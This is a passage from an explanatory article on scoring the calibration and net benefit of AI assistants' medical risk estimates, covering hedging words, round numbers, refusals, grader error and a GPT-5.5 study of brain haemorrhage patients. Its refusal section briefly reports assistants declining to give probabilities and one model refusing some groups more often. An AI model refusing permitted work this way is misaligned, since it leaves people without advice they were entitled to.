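Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, found the same pattern in simulations. They generated 500,000 patients at a time with a known risk, at event rates of 1%, 20% and 70%, and then distorted the correct predictions by set amounts. Every kind of miscalibration lowered net benefit. Whether it made the model worse than a default depended on where the threshold lay relative to the event rate:

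- Predictions that were too low could do harm at thresholds below the event rate, where they talked people out of acting.
- Predictions that were too high could do harm at thresholds above the event rate, where they talked people into acting.
- Predictions that were too extreme could do harm on both sides.
- Predictions that were too timid, with the average right, never did harm.

The last result depends on the average prediction. If an assistant gave our two groups predictions of 15% and 20%, they would be far too close together and far too low. At a threshold of 22%, nobody would act, although everyone should.

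The damage was smaller when the model discriminated well and when the threshold was close to the event rate. Predictions that are too extreme are still correct at one probability, usually near the event rate. With an event rate of 20% and a slope of 0.25, that probability was 28%.

Published models have been harmful both when they overestimated risk and when they underestimated it. A version of the Framingham model that overestimated cardiovascular risk in Britain was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher, in a population where 6.6% of women and 8.7% of men had an event within ten years. The Sunnybrook prostate cancer model underestimated risk and was harmful at some thresholds below the event rate of 41%, even though it ranked patients better than the PCPT model did, with an AUC of 0.67 against 0.61. At thresholds up to about 30%, neither model was better than giving every man a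 biopsy, and few men would wait until their risk was that high to have one.

Van Calster and Vickers also built their own model, using data from 150 Norwegian men treated with chemotherapy for testicular cancer. It predicted whether the lymph nodes left after treatment contained only benign tissue, in which case surgery has no benefit. On 315 patients in Indiana, the calibration slope was 0.53. The model did worse than assuming every patient's tissue was benign at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than assuming none was benign at thresholds between 65% and 90%. The upper range is probably the one that matters, because a surgeon would want to be fairly sure that the tissue was benign before leaving it in place. Recalibration removed the harm, but this was a favourable test because the correction was derived from the same 315 patients.

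### Why the curve crosses the default lines

Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, reduces these patterns to two comparisons. A model beats acting on no one if the people at or above the threshold have an event rate higher than the threshold. It beats acting on everyone if the people below the threshold have an event rate lower than the threshold. The algebra also gives the size of each difference:

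advantage over no one = share who act / (1 − *t*) × (their event rate − *t*)

advantage over everyone = share who don't act / (1 − *t*) × (*t* − their event rate)

In the 10%/90% example with a threshold of 20%, half the patients don't act and 25% of them have the event. The second formula gives 0.5/0.8 × (0.20 − 0.25) = −0.031, which is the gap between 0.344 and 0.375.

The same check can be applied to the chest-pain example, in which an assistant told 500 people their risk was 2% and another 500 that it was 10%, when the real rates were 4% and 8%. At a threshold of 3%, the people told 2% would stay at home despite a real risk of 4%, and following the assistant would have a lower net benefit than sending everyone to hospital (0.026 against 0.031). At emergency medicine's usual threshold of 1%, everyone would go to hospital whichever number they heard, so the assistant would neither help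 nor harm anyone.

A decision therefore doesn't require exact calibration. An assistant that says 20% and 80% when the true risks are 10% and 90% does no worse than a default at any threshold, because each group's true risk is further from 50% than its stated risk.

Moderate calibration prevents harm in the population as a whole, but not necessarily in every group within it. In one of Hoessly's examples, a model gives 50 men and 50 women risks of either 20% or 80%, and both figures are exactly right for the 100 people together. But only 40% of the men given a risk of 80% have the event, while 60% of the women given a risk of 20% do. At a threshold of 50%, using the model is worse for the men than acting on none of them and worse for the women than acting on all of them, though for the whole group it is better than acting on everyone or on no one.

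### When people's benefits and costs differ

The derivation used the same *B* and *C* for everyone. Kerr and colleagues object that people often read a decision curve as if it covered a mixed population, with cautious patients at one threshold and reluctant ones at another. They construct a population with two subgroups, whose thresholds are 40% and 60%, and two models whose curves for the whole population are almost identical.

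| | Model I | Model II |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population, read at 40% | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Subgroup whose threshold is 40% | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| Whole population, read at 60% | 0.140 | 0.134 |
| Subgroup whose threshold is 60% | 0.140 | 0.191 |

The first subgroup should use model I and the second should use model II, but the population curves make the choice look unimportant because model II gives the two subgroups different spreads of risk. Kerr and colleagues recommend a separate curve for each subgroup and conclude that the curves are useless if benefit and harm differ for every patient.

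Vickers and his co-authors defend the usual reading in their 2016 paper. They argue that the range of thresholds already captures differences in preference, and that the method addresses the policy question of whether doctors should use the model. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) adds that decision curves are a research tool, not something to consult with a patient in the room.

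This defence works when preferences are unrelated to risk. If squeamish and unsqueamish men have the same distribution of risks and outcomes, the population curve is right for both. The defence fails when preferences and risk are correlated, as they often will be. For example, older people have more heart disease and may also suffer more from invasive tests, which would raise their threshold. Separate curves by age would solve this problem if the study had enough people in each age group.

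### Thresholds chosen after the curve

Reading the best threshold off a finished decision curve is a mistake, and Kerr and colleagues describe two versions of it. One is to pick the highest point, which leads to a very low threshold because the curves usually fall from left to right. The other is to pick the point where the model is furthest above the defaults, which tends to lead to a high threshold. In the 10%/90% example, these two rules would give thresholds of 0% and 50% for the same patients.

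The predictions and outcomes behind a decision curve don't show how unpleasant a biopsy is or how much an early diagnosis helps, so they can't determine what threshold anyone should have. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* reaches the same conclusion. The threshold has to come from elsewhere, sometimes from an official body. According to *Developing clinical prediction models*, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends cholesterol-lowering treatment at a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10% or more. When everyone accepts the same threshold, the net benefit at that threshold is enough, and the full curve isn't needed.

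Vickers and colleagues reply that if nobody can name even a rough range of threshold probabilities, the prediction can't guide a decision anyway. A patient who hears "40%" can't use it to decide what to do without some idea of whether that is high or low.

### Sampling error

Net benefit is an estimate, and statisticians disagree about whether to report its uncertainty in the usual way. In *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue against significance tests. They imagine a traveller choosing between two buses to catch a train. One has arrived in time on 70% of past trips and the other on 67%. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the traveller must take one and should take the first.

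One medical example is a well-calibrated model for prostate biopsy with an AUC of 0.76, tested on 600 men. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.167, compared with 0.157 for biopsying everyone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. A study would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of a significant result at that threshold, and about 12,000 men at a threshold of 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 would probably not be enough. If doctors waited for a significant result, they would keep doing about 9 needless biopsies per 100 men.

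Other statisticians want the intervals reported. The 2023 paper cites an editorial in which Kerr and co-authors write that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty, especially where the current policy is to treat no one. Hoessly also recommends confidence bands.

The 10%/90% example suggests that both sides are partly right. With 1,000 patients, the assistant's disadvantage against acting on everyone at the 20% threshold is 0.031, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.055. With 40 patients in the same proportions, the estimate is unchanged, but the interval runs from a disadvantage of 0.15 to an advantage of 0.09. A doctor who had to decide today from those 40 patients alone should still ignore the assistant. But a hospital choosing whether to introduce one can usually wait, and it needs to know how weak the evidence is. Vickers and colleagues take a similar view. They would use uncertainty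 to decide whether more research is worth its cost, and they call for more validation data when the interval shows a clear possibility of harm.

The size of the difference can also matter because some predictions are burdensome to obtain. If a model needs a scan, researchers can ask how many scans they would accept to find one case if the scan were perfectly accurate. If the answer is 30, they subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from the model's net benefit at every threshold. For a question typed into an assistant, this deduction would be close to zero.

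### Comparison with cost curves

Computer scientists developed a similar tool, the cost curve, which plots the expected loss from wrong classifications against the relative cost of the two kinds of error. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compare the two methods. The closest relative of the decision curve is a type of cost curve called the Brier curve, which likewise takes the predictions at face value and uses the cost ratio to set the threshold. The definitions imply that

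Brier loss = 2 × (1 − *t*) × (event rate − net benefit)

At any one threshold, the model with the higher net benefit always has the lower loss, so both methods lead to the same choice of model.

Net benefit and the Brier curve do differ in how they weight thresholds against each other. In the 10%/90% example, net benefit falls short of the better default by 0.031 at a threshold of 20% and by 0.125 at 80%, so the harm looks four times as large at 80%. On the Brier curve, both shortfalls are 0.05. Net benefit fixes the value of a caught case at 1 for every threshold, while the Brier curve fixes the sum of the harms from a false positive and a false negative. Both are conventions rather than facts about patients. Millard and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't compare or add up either measure across thresholds unless they can justify the weighting.

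The area under the Brier curve is the Brier score, which adds up losses over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, including many that no patient has. The overconfident and the timid assistant could both score 0.210 because their losses add up to the same total but occur at different thresholds. Performance at a threshold of 60% doesn't matter to someone with chest pain whose threshold is a few per cent.

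Millard and colleagues also suggest plotting an upper envelope, the highest net benefit that any cut-off on the model's scores could achieve at each threshold. The distance between the envelope and the model's own curve shows how much net benefit recalibration could add. In the 10%/90% example, the envelope is the recalibrated assistant's curve.

### Net benefit and patients' health

A positive net benefit does not show that patients fare better once a model is in use, because researchers can draw a decision curve from the records of patients whose doctors never saw the model's output. *When impact trials are not feasible* treats the method as a way to estimate a model's potential impact. Its example is an equation that predicts kidney failure, with a rule that anyone whose two-year risk is 20% or more has an operation to prepare a blood vessel for dialysis. The calculation counts each such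 patient who soon starts dialysis as a true positive. This assumes that the operation would have taken place and gone as expected.

The threshold also depends on an assumption about how much treatment helps. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of people and cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking at a heart attack risk of 10% or more. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold drops to 5%. A decision curve can't show whether doctors have overrated the drug, so a model may look useful at a threshold of 5% when nobody with a 5% risk should be taking it.

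The default lines may not match what people do now. Without an assistant, some people with chest pain go to hospital and others wait, and their own judgement may do better than both defaults. A study that recorded what people would have done unaided could plot that judgement as another line.

Finally, the calculation assumes that everyone above the threshold acts and nobody below it does. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always behave this way in practice, and suggest impact studies, which measure how a model affects decisions and patients' outcomes. In a decision curve, a heart attack would count as caught if the assistant reported a 30% risk and that was above the threshold, even if the person decided it was probably indigestion and didn't seek help.

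## How can an assistant's statement of uncertainty be turned into something the tests can score?

The calibration slope needs a probability for each person and a record of whether the event happened. Net benefit also needs one specified action, such as going to hospital, that depends on the probability. A validation study of the HEART score has all of this from the start, but ordinary advice from an assistant may have none of it. For example, an assistant might tell someone who describes chest pain that a heart problem is "unlikely, but see a doctor if it gets worse". That answer gives no number, no period within which the heart problem would have to appear, and no specific action tied to a probability.

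Researchers can fill these gaps, but some of the choices they must make can double or halve a calibration slope even when the answers and the patients stay the same.

### Hedging words

One way to score a statement of uncertainty is to replace each probability word with the percentage that people take it to mean. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people understand such words in health information and how much they like them.

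| Word | Pooled average | Lowest and highest study average | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% | not reported |
| Common | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | not reported |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |

The average probabilities that patients assign to these words are in a sensible order, but individuals differ so much that one patient can assign "rare" a higher probability than another assigns "common". In 10 of the 12 groups asked about their preferences, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words.

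Official definitions don't help, because readers don't interpret the words that way. On European drug labels, "rare" means a risk of 0.01% to 0.1%, but if an assistant repeats the word from a leaflet, the average reader will imagine a risk at least a hundred times higher. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients on statins, whose average estimate of the risk was 34% when side effects were called "common" and 8% when the equivalent number was given.

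Language models interpret words such as "unlikely" and "possible" roughly as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 such expressions. The models ranked them in the same order as people do but gave somewhat higher values. The gap was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51%, compared with 37% in an older synthesis of 20 human studies. A reader may therefore infer a lower risk from these words than the model would have stated as a number.

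The same researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 percentage points on average. Mistral-7B, a small model, was off by 27 points, which is worse than the 25 it would have scored by always answering 50. Researchers could therefore ask a large model what number it assigns to "unlikely", but even an error of 4.5 points is too big when the question is whether a risk is 1% or 5%. Petridis and colleagues showed the words without any context, but they cite earlier work in which models gave the same word a higher number when they believed the statement attached to it.

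The probabilities assigned to an assistant's words can decide the result of the test. Suppose an assistant tells 500 people that a heart problem is "unlikely" and 20% of them have one, and tells another 500 that it is "likely" and 70% of them have one. With the lay averages of 18% and 72%, the slope is 0.91, so the assistant's estimates look slightly too extreme. The ten-step scale in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* puts "Unlikely" at 30–40% and "Likely" at 60–70%. With the midpoints of those ranges, the slope is 1.80, so the estimates look far too moderate.

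Both translations give the same AUC. For this reason, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, scored "high", "medium" and "low" confidence on ranking alone. Researchers can also leave the words untranslated and report how often the event followed each one. "Of the people told 'unlikely', 20% had a heart problem" is useful to the next patient, but it can't show that the assistant was miscalibrated, because the assistant never gave a number.

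### Zeros and round numbers

Assistants that do give numbers sometimes say 0% or 100%. The regression can't use these values because their log-odds are infinite, so researchers have to drop them or clip them, which means replacing them with slightly less extreme values. According to *Calibration performance*, the manual page for a function that computes calibration slopes in the programming language R, the function does not allow such predictions by default. If the user overrides that, it replaces 0 with one in 100 million.

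Suppose an assistant tells 500 people with chest pain that their risk is 0% and another 500 that it is 20%. Ten people in the first group (2%) and 100 in the second (20%) have a heart problem.

| Replacement for 0% | Log-odds | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | 0.45 |
| 0.000001% (one in 100 million) | −18.42 | 0.15 |

In a small test, one wrong answer of 0% can lower the slope sharply. The earlier example, with 40 patients, half told 10% and half told 90%, had a slope of 0.5. Adding one patient who was told 0% and had the event lowers the slope to 0.40 if researchers clip the 0% to 1%, and to 0.12 if they clip it to one in 100 million.

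Dropping the 0% answers would be worse than replacing them, because it would remove the assistant's most confident mistakes. It seems better to choose the replacement value before looking at the outcomes, show the slope for a few other values, and report the event rate among people told 0% separately. Net benefit can be calculated without a replacement, since someone told 0% stays at home at any threshold above zero. Researchers should use the original numbers for it, because replacing 0% with 1% would send those people to hospital at a threshold of 1%.

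Some zeros come from rounding. If an assistant knew every patient's risk exactly but rounded to the nearest 5%, it would report 0% for everyone with a risk below 2.5%. That group includes patients on both sides of emergency medicine's 1% threshold, so the reported risk couldn't distinguish those who should go to hospital from those who could wait.

Most of the evidence on rounding concerns confidence in quiz answers, and stated risks may be more varied. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 to 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues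 (2026) found that three small open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses.

Changing the scale helps only a little. Dai and Wang found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better on a scale from 0 to 20. But *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that one model used only seven distinct values on a scale from 0 to 9, mostly the top two.

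When most answers give the same probability, the calibration slope depends heavily on the few that don't. Suppose an assistant tells 960 people that their risk is 10% and 40 people that it is 50%, and the event happens to 192 of the first group (20%) and 20 of the second (50%). The slope is 0.63. Four more events among the 40 would raise it to 0.82, and four fewer would lower it to 0.45. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.92, about four times as wide as when 1,000 patients were split evenly between 10% and 90%. With only two stated values, researchers also couldn't tell whether a straight line was the right shape.

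### Numbers the user didn't ask for

Researchers can ask the assistant for a percentage so that they don't have to interpret hedging words, but the person at home may never ask for one. The request might also change the advice, since an assistant that has just written "3%" could be less likely to recommend an ambulance.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompts with and without a request for confidence on eight tasks. Accuracy was the same. In models trained to follow instructions, as assistants are, no other measure changed significantly either. In base models, without this training, the internal probabilities changed modestly. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the models included the older Llama 2, and accuracy on set tasks is weak evidence that several paragraphs of medical advice would stay the same.

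A safer procedure is to ask for the probability in a second message, after the assistant has finished its advice. The request then can't change the advice, although its wording still affects the number.

### Refusals and "see a doctor"

Assistants sometimes decline to give a probability. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions and counted every refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. They argue that leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they are. For a patient's risk, the closest equivalent would be to enter the average risk of the group, as if the assistant had added no information. This is a rough substitute because a refusal doesn't always express uncertainty, and many of the refusals in *ConfidenceBench* were about copyright.

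In medical advice, a refusal often comes with a recommendation to see a doctor, and that recommendation may be the most useful part of the response. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain consult an assistant, and 100 of them have a heart problem. The assistant tells 800 people that their risk is 5%, and 40 of them (5%) have a heart problem. It gives the other 200 no number and tells them to go to hospital, and 60 of them (30%) have a heart problem.

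If researchers drop the 200 people who were advised to go to hospital but given no number, the assistant looks perfectly calibrated on average but useless at a threshold of 10%, because nobody who received a number would go. If researchers keep the 200 and assume they follow the advice, the net benefit is 0.060 − 0.140 × 1/9 = 0.044, while sending everyone or no one gives 0. If the 200 stay at home, the net benefit is also 0. A study that doesn't know what people did could report both net benefits.

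A clear recommendation divides people into those who should act and those who shouldn't, as the prostate marker did, so researchers can calculate its net benefit at any threshold without a stated probability. The recommendation in this example has a higher net benefit than both defaults at thresholds between 5% and 30%. At 1% it does worse than sending everyone, because the people it doesn't send still have a risk of 5%. Researchers can't calculate a slope from recommendations alone.

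An assistant that tells everyone to see a doctor has the same net benefit as acting on everyone. "See a doctor" is also vague, since it could mean an ambulance now or an appointment next month, so researchers have to decide beforehand which wordings count as the action.

A model's refusal rate is weak evidence of whether it refuses in the right cases. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) points out that a prompt asking for more caution can raise the refusal rate without making the model better at recognising what it doesn't know. *RefusalBench* (2025) partly addresses this problem. Its prompt requires the model to give a confidence level even when it refuses, and the benchmark scores the calibration of answers and refusals separately.

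Refusals may also be more common for some groups of people than for others. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on two datasets designed to reveal bias, so we can't tell from this result how widespread the problem is. But if an assistant often refused older patients, a test that dropped refusals would be a poor measure of how well it served them.

### When a grader decides what is correct

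When an assistant states its confidence in open-ended advice, the event being predicted is that the advice is correct. Hospital records can show whether a patient had a heart attack, but somebody has to judge whether advice is correct. McKinney and colleagues note that free text may have no single correct version, so studies often have clinicians or another language model mark it against a list of criteria. Calculating the calibration slope requires a yes-or-no outcome, so researchers must also decide how many criteria an answer has to meet to count as correct.

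Graders make mistakes, and these bias the slope even when they have nothing to do with the assistant's confidence. Let *θ* be the true share of correct answers. A grader marks a fraction *q*₁ of the correct answers as correct (its sensitivity) and a fraction *q*₀ of the wrong ones as wrong (its specificity). The share it marks as correct is then, on average,

measured share = *q*₁ × *θ* + (1 − *q*₀) × (1 − *θ*)

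Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant gives 500 answers with 60% confidence and 500 with 95%. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, it will mark about 58% of the first group and 86% of the second as correct. The calibration slope then drops from 1 to 0.59, which makes the assistant appear badly overconfident.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating the two error rates on a sample that humans have also graded, and using them to correct the measured accuracy. One such correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reviews, turns the formula round:

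*θ* = (measured share + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Applying the correction to each confidence level in the example turns 58% back into 60% and 86% back into 95%. This works only if the grader is equally reliable at both levels. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that using one correction for two models can reverse their ranking if the grader judges one model's answers more accurately than the other's. The same could happen between confidence levels in a single test if a confident tone makes wrong answers more convincing to the grader.

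Even simple quiz questions produce grading errors. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and checked by hand every answer that the automatic marking had rejected. The marking had rejected "Hazell" where the full name was "James Hazell", and the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who won eight. After the researchers corrected such errors and removed one disputed question, accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for one model and from 88% to 92% for the other. They also had a language model check biographical claims against Wikipedia, and 15 of the 20 claims it labelled as contradicted were mislabelled. As they point out, a correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. But they describe checking only the rejected trivia answers,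 so any wrong answers that the marking had accepted would have stayed in the results.

### Which kinds of advice qualify

In *Agentic AI in medicine*, a review of 557 studies, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) consider decision curve analysis suitable when a predicted risk leads to a specified action, such as a further test, a treatment or triage. They advise against using it as a general measure of usefulness for free text or open-ended dialogue. McKinney and colleagues likewise call it most useful when an output leads directly to a clinical action.

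This seems right for a whole conversation, since no single action would represent everything in it. But the chest-pain example shows that one recommendation within a conversation can still qualify. Advice qualifies when researchers can define an event and an action, and when a missed case and a needless action each matter about as much for one person as for another. The table applies these criteria to four kinds of advice.

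| Advice | Possible event | Action | Calibration slope | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Heart attack within 30 days | Go to hospital | Suitable | Suitable |
| Drug interaction | Serious bleed within 30 days | Avoid the combination | Suitable, but needs a very large study | Suitable if some people take both drugs anyway |
| Legal dispute | The court finds for the person | Sue | Only for cases that reach judgment | Poor, because the stakes vary |
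| Investment | A share beats the market within a year | Buy | Suitable over many periods | Poor, because the size of the gain matters |

Emergency triage fits best because the outcome is known within weeks, the action is a single decision, and doctors broadly agree on a threshold. The main practical difficulty is following up with the people who stayed at home.

When someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, an assistant can state its confidence that its answer is correct or the risk that the person will bleed. Researchers can test the confidence by checking answers against a reference work, but testing the risk requires data on people who took both drugs. If 1% of them bleed, a study needs about 10,000 people to observe 100 bleeds. If a warning leads people to avoid the combination, researchers also can't observe whether those people would have bled.

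If an assistant tells someone in a legal dispute "you have a 70% chance of winning", researchers can score that probability against the court's judgment. Cases that settle never get a judgment, and they probably differ from those that go to court. The threshold for suing depends on the money involved. If losing would cost £4,000, suing is worthwhile above a 29% chance of winning when the gain would be £10,000, and above 7% when it would be £50,000. Calculating net benefit at one common threshold would treat these claims as equal. If researchers know the sums, they can add up the money won and lost instead.

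The calibration slope is easy to calculate for investment forecasts, which can have a precise event and a fixed date. But the same news moves many shares together, so 1,000 forecasts for one year contain much less information than forecasts for 1,000 unrelated patients, and it is easy to trust the slope too much. Net benefit suits these forecasts poorly because it would count a share that beat the market by 1% and one that beat it by 80% as equal successes, so an investor would learn more from the returns.

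## How well do assistants estimate a patient's risk?

The first tests of assistants' risk estimates used no patient outcomes. In 2023, researchers described 500 invented patients to ChatGPT and asked what risk of cardiovascular disease a standard formula, the Pooled Cohort Equations, would assign to each. ChatGPT's estimates were consistently too low, had a correlation of only 0.46 with the formula's, and changed when the researchers repeated the prompt. They also rose when the prompt placed the patients in a clinic for poorer people and fell when it placed them in an affluent suburb.

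Newer models do better at similar tasks. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eleven language models and eight clinicians sorted written cases into a guideline's three risk classes. GPT-5 and GPT-4o agreed with the correct classes somewhat better than the clinicians (weighted kappas of 0.68 and 0.69, against 0.52 for the clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement). But a formula or guideline can be wrong about risk, as the Framingham model was in Britain, so it is better to test estimates against real patients' outcomes.

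### GPT-5.5 and patients with a brain haemorrhage

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be the fullest test of this kind. It studied 216 intensive care patients in Antalya, Turkey, who had bled around the brain from a burst aneurysm. In the two weeks after such a bleed, part of the brain can lose its blood supply, a complication called delayed cerebral ischaemia. Three doctors who didn't see the predictions judged from the records that 60 patients had this complication and 141 did not. They couldn't decide about the other 15, and the main analysis excludes them.

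The researchers gave each patient's data to ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Thinking) in three separate chats. The first contained data from day 1, the second from days 1 and 3, and the third from days 1, 3 and 5. In each chat, the assistant gave a risk label (low, moderate or high), a probability of ischaemia and its confidence in that estimate. Two intensive care specialists, each with more than 20 years' experience as a doctor, assessed the same data but chose one of four probability ranges, such as 26–50%, instead of giving an exact figure.

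| Data from | AUC of GPT-5.5 | AUCs of the specialists | GPT-5.5's slope (95% interval) | GPT-5.5's intercept (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.703 | 0.724 and 0.712 | 0.807 (0.436 to 1.178) | −0.037 (−0.363 to 0.290) |
| Days 1 and 3 | 0.709 | 0.728 and 0.725 | 0.897 (0.505 to 1.289) | −0.240 (−0.565 to 0.085) |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 0.747 | 0.764 and 0.738 | 0.969 (0.590 to 1.348) | −0.348 (−0.677 to −0.019) |

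GPT-5.5 ranked the patients about as well as the specialists did. Ay and colleagues had decided in advance to call it "non-inferior" if they could rule out an AUC more than 0.10 below a specialist's, and it met that criterion at all three time points. That margin is generous when the AUCs are only about 0.7. GPT-5.5 also had an advantage because it gave exact percentages, while the specialists chose among four ranges. When the researchers sorted its day-1 probabilities into those ranges, its AUC fell to 0.666 and it no longer met the criterion at that time point.

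The slopes are encouraging, but the intervals around them are very wide. On day 1, the true slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.44, which would make the assistant badly overconfident, to 1.18, which would make it slightly underconfident. The study had only 60 events, and narrowing the intervals to a width of 0.3 would take six or seven times as many patients.

The intercepts suggest that the assistant mildly overestimated risk, and did so more as it received more data. The width of their intervals suggests that these intercepts measure calibration-in-the-large. If so, the last one means that when the assistant stated a 40% risk, the real risk was about 32%.

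GPT-5.5's Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.189. Giving every patient the average risk of 29.9% would have scored 0.209, so the assistant's estimates lowered the score by only about a tenth. Delayed ischaemia is hard to predict, and the specialists' AUCs suggest that they predicted it about as well as the assistant did.

The rise in AUC from day 1 to day 5 probably doesn't mean that the extra data helped. By day 5, 16 of the 60 patients who developed ischaemia already had it, so the later data could include its effects. The definition of ischaemia included a fall in the score doctors use to measure consciousness, which both the assistant and the specialists saw. Among the 185 patients without ischaemia by day 5, the assistant's AUC barely changed across the three time points (0.706, 0.700 and 0.710). The day-5 intercept includes the 16 early cases. Leaving them out would make the overestimate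 larger, because each exclusion removes one observed event but less than one predicted event.

### The decision curve and its limits

For the decision curve, Ay and colleagues defined the action as treating a patient as high-risk, with intensive monitoring or further scans. GPT-5.5's net benefit was higher than that of monitoring everyone or no one, particularly at low to moderate thresholds, and its curves largely overlapped the specialists'. A rough calculation from the paper's sensitivity and specificity, using day-1 data and a threshold of 35%, gives a net benefit of about 0.07, compared with −0.08 for monitoring everyone and 0 for monitoring no one. The 0.07 is probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked 35% as the cut-off that best separated the same patients.

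The specialists' curves are cruder than the assistant's because the analysis replaced each of the specialists' ranges with its midpoint. It assigned a risk of 12.5% to every patient in the lowest range and 37.5% to every patient in the next. A doctor with a threshold of 15% and one with a threshold of 35% would therefore act on the same patients. Overlapping curves are thus weak evidence that the assistant is as useful as a specialist who gives exact probabilities.

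Ay and colleagues call their decision curve exploratory, and all the patients came from one hospital. The study also excluded 13 patients who died or were declared brain-dead before day 5, so it can't show how the assistant would do with the most severe cases.

### Fewer missed cases, more false alarms

GPT-5.5 was less likely than the specialists to give a "low" label to patients who later developed ischaemia, an error that Ay and colleagues call false reassurance. It made this error for 11.7% of these patients when given day-1 data, 5.0% with data up to day 3 and 3.3% with data up to day 5. The first specialist's rates were between 11.7% and 15.0%, and the second's between 16.7% and 23.3%.

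The assistant achieved this by using the "low" label sparingly. It gave that label to 30.5% of the patients who stayed free of ischaemia, while the specialists gave it to about 53%. Ay and colleagues conclude that the assistant was more cautious than the specialists but no better at distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

Whether GPT-5.5's caution was worthwhile depends on the threshold, the risk at which a doctor would act. Over the three time points together, it gave 12 false reassurances in 180 assessments of patients who developed ischaemia, while the first specialist gave 25 and the second gave 36. In the 423 assessments of patients who did not develop ischaemia, it raised roughly 95 more false alarms than either specialist. That is about 7 extra false alarms for each false reassurance avoided compared with the first specialist, and about 4 compared with the second. By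 net benefit, a doctor should prefer the assistant's labels to the first specialist's at thresholds below about 12%, and to the second's at thresholds below about 20%. Such thresholds seem reasonable if the action is closer observation, but less so if it is a scan that another patient needs.

A user who weighs these errors differently may not be able to change the assistant's cut-off by saying so in the prompt. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four open models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. The prompts stated how many times worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. They used three wordings with each model, and only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording gave answers that shifted correctly as the stated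 weight on either error increased.

The models' internal activations held enough information about the women's risk for the researchers to predict diabetes with an AUC of about 0.83, as good as a conventional classifier. The models had difficulty combining that risk with the stated costs. They came from the older Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, so GPT-5.5 may well do better. Still, it seems safer to ask an assistant for a probability and compare it with one's own threshold than to rely on its label.

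### Stable risks and uninformative confidence

Ay and colleagues repeated the assessments of 20 patients in two more new chats. GPT-5.5's probabilities had a repeatability of 0.968, so about 97% of their variation came from differences between patients. Two runs for the same patient differed by 3.9 percentage points on average. But the repeats all used one fixed prompt and took place within a few days. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* reports that predictions of death after a brain haemorrhage varied substantially between prompts.

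The repeatability of the assistant's stated confidence was only 0.527, perhaps partly because it reported similar confidence for nearly every patient. Its confidence averaged 74.0 to 74.6 when its prediction was correct and 73.0 to 73.1 when it was wrong.

About a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong. That is roughly the error rate that a confidence of 75% should imply, although Ay and colleagues treat it as a warning. The near-identical averages are more worrying, because a doctor could learn very little from the confidence figure about which predictions to distrust. Predictions with lower confidence were still wrong more often.

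### Good ranking with the wrong average

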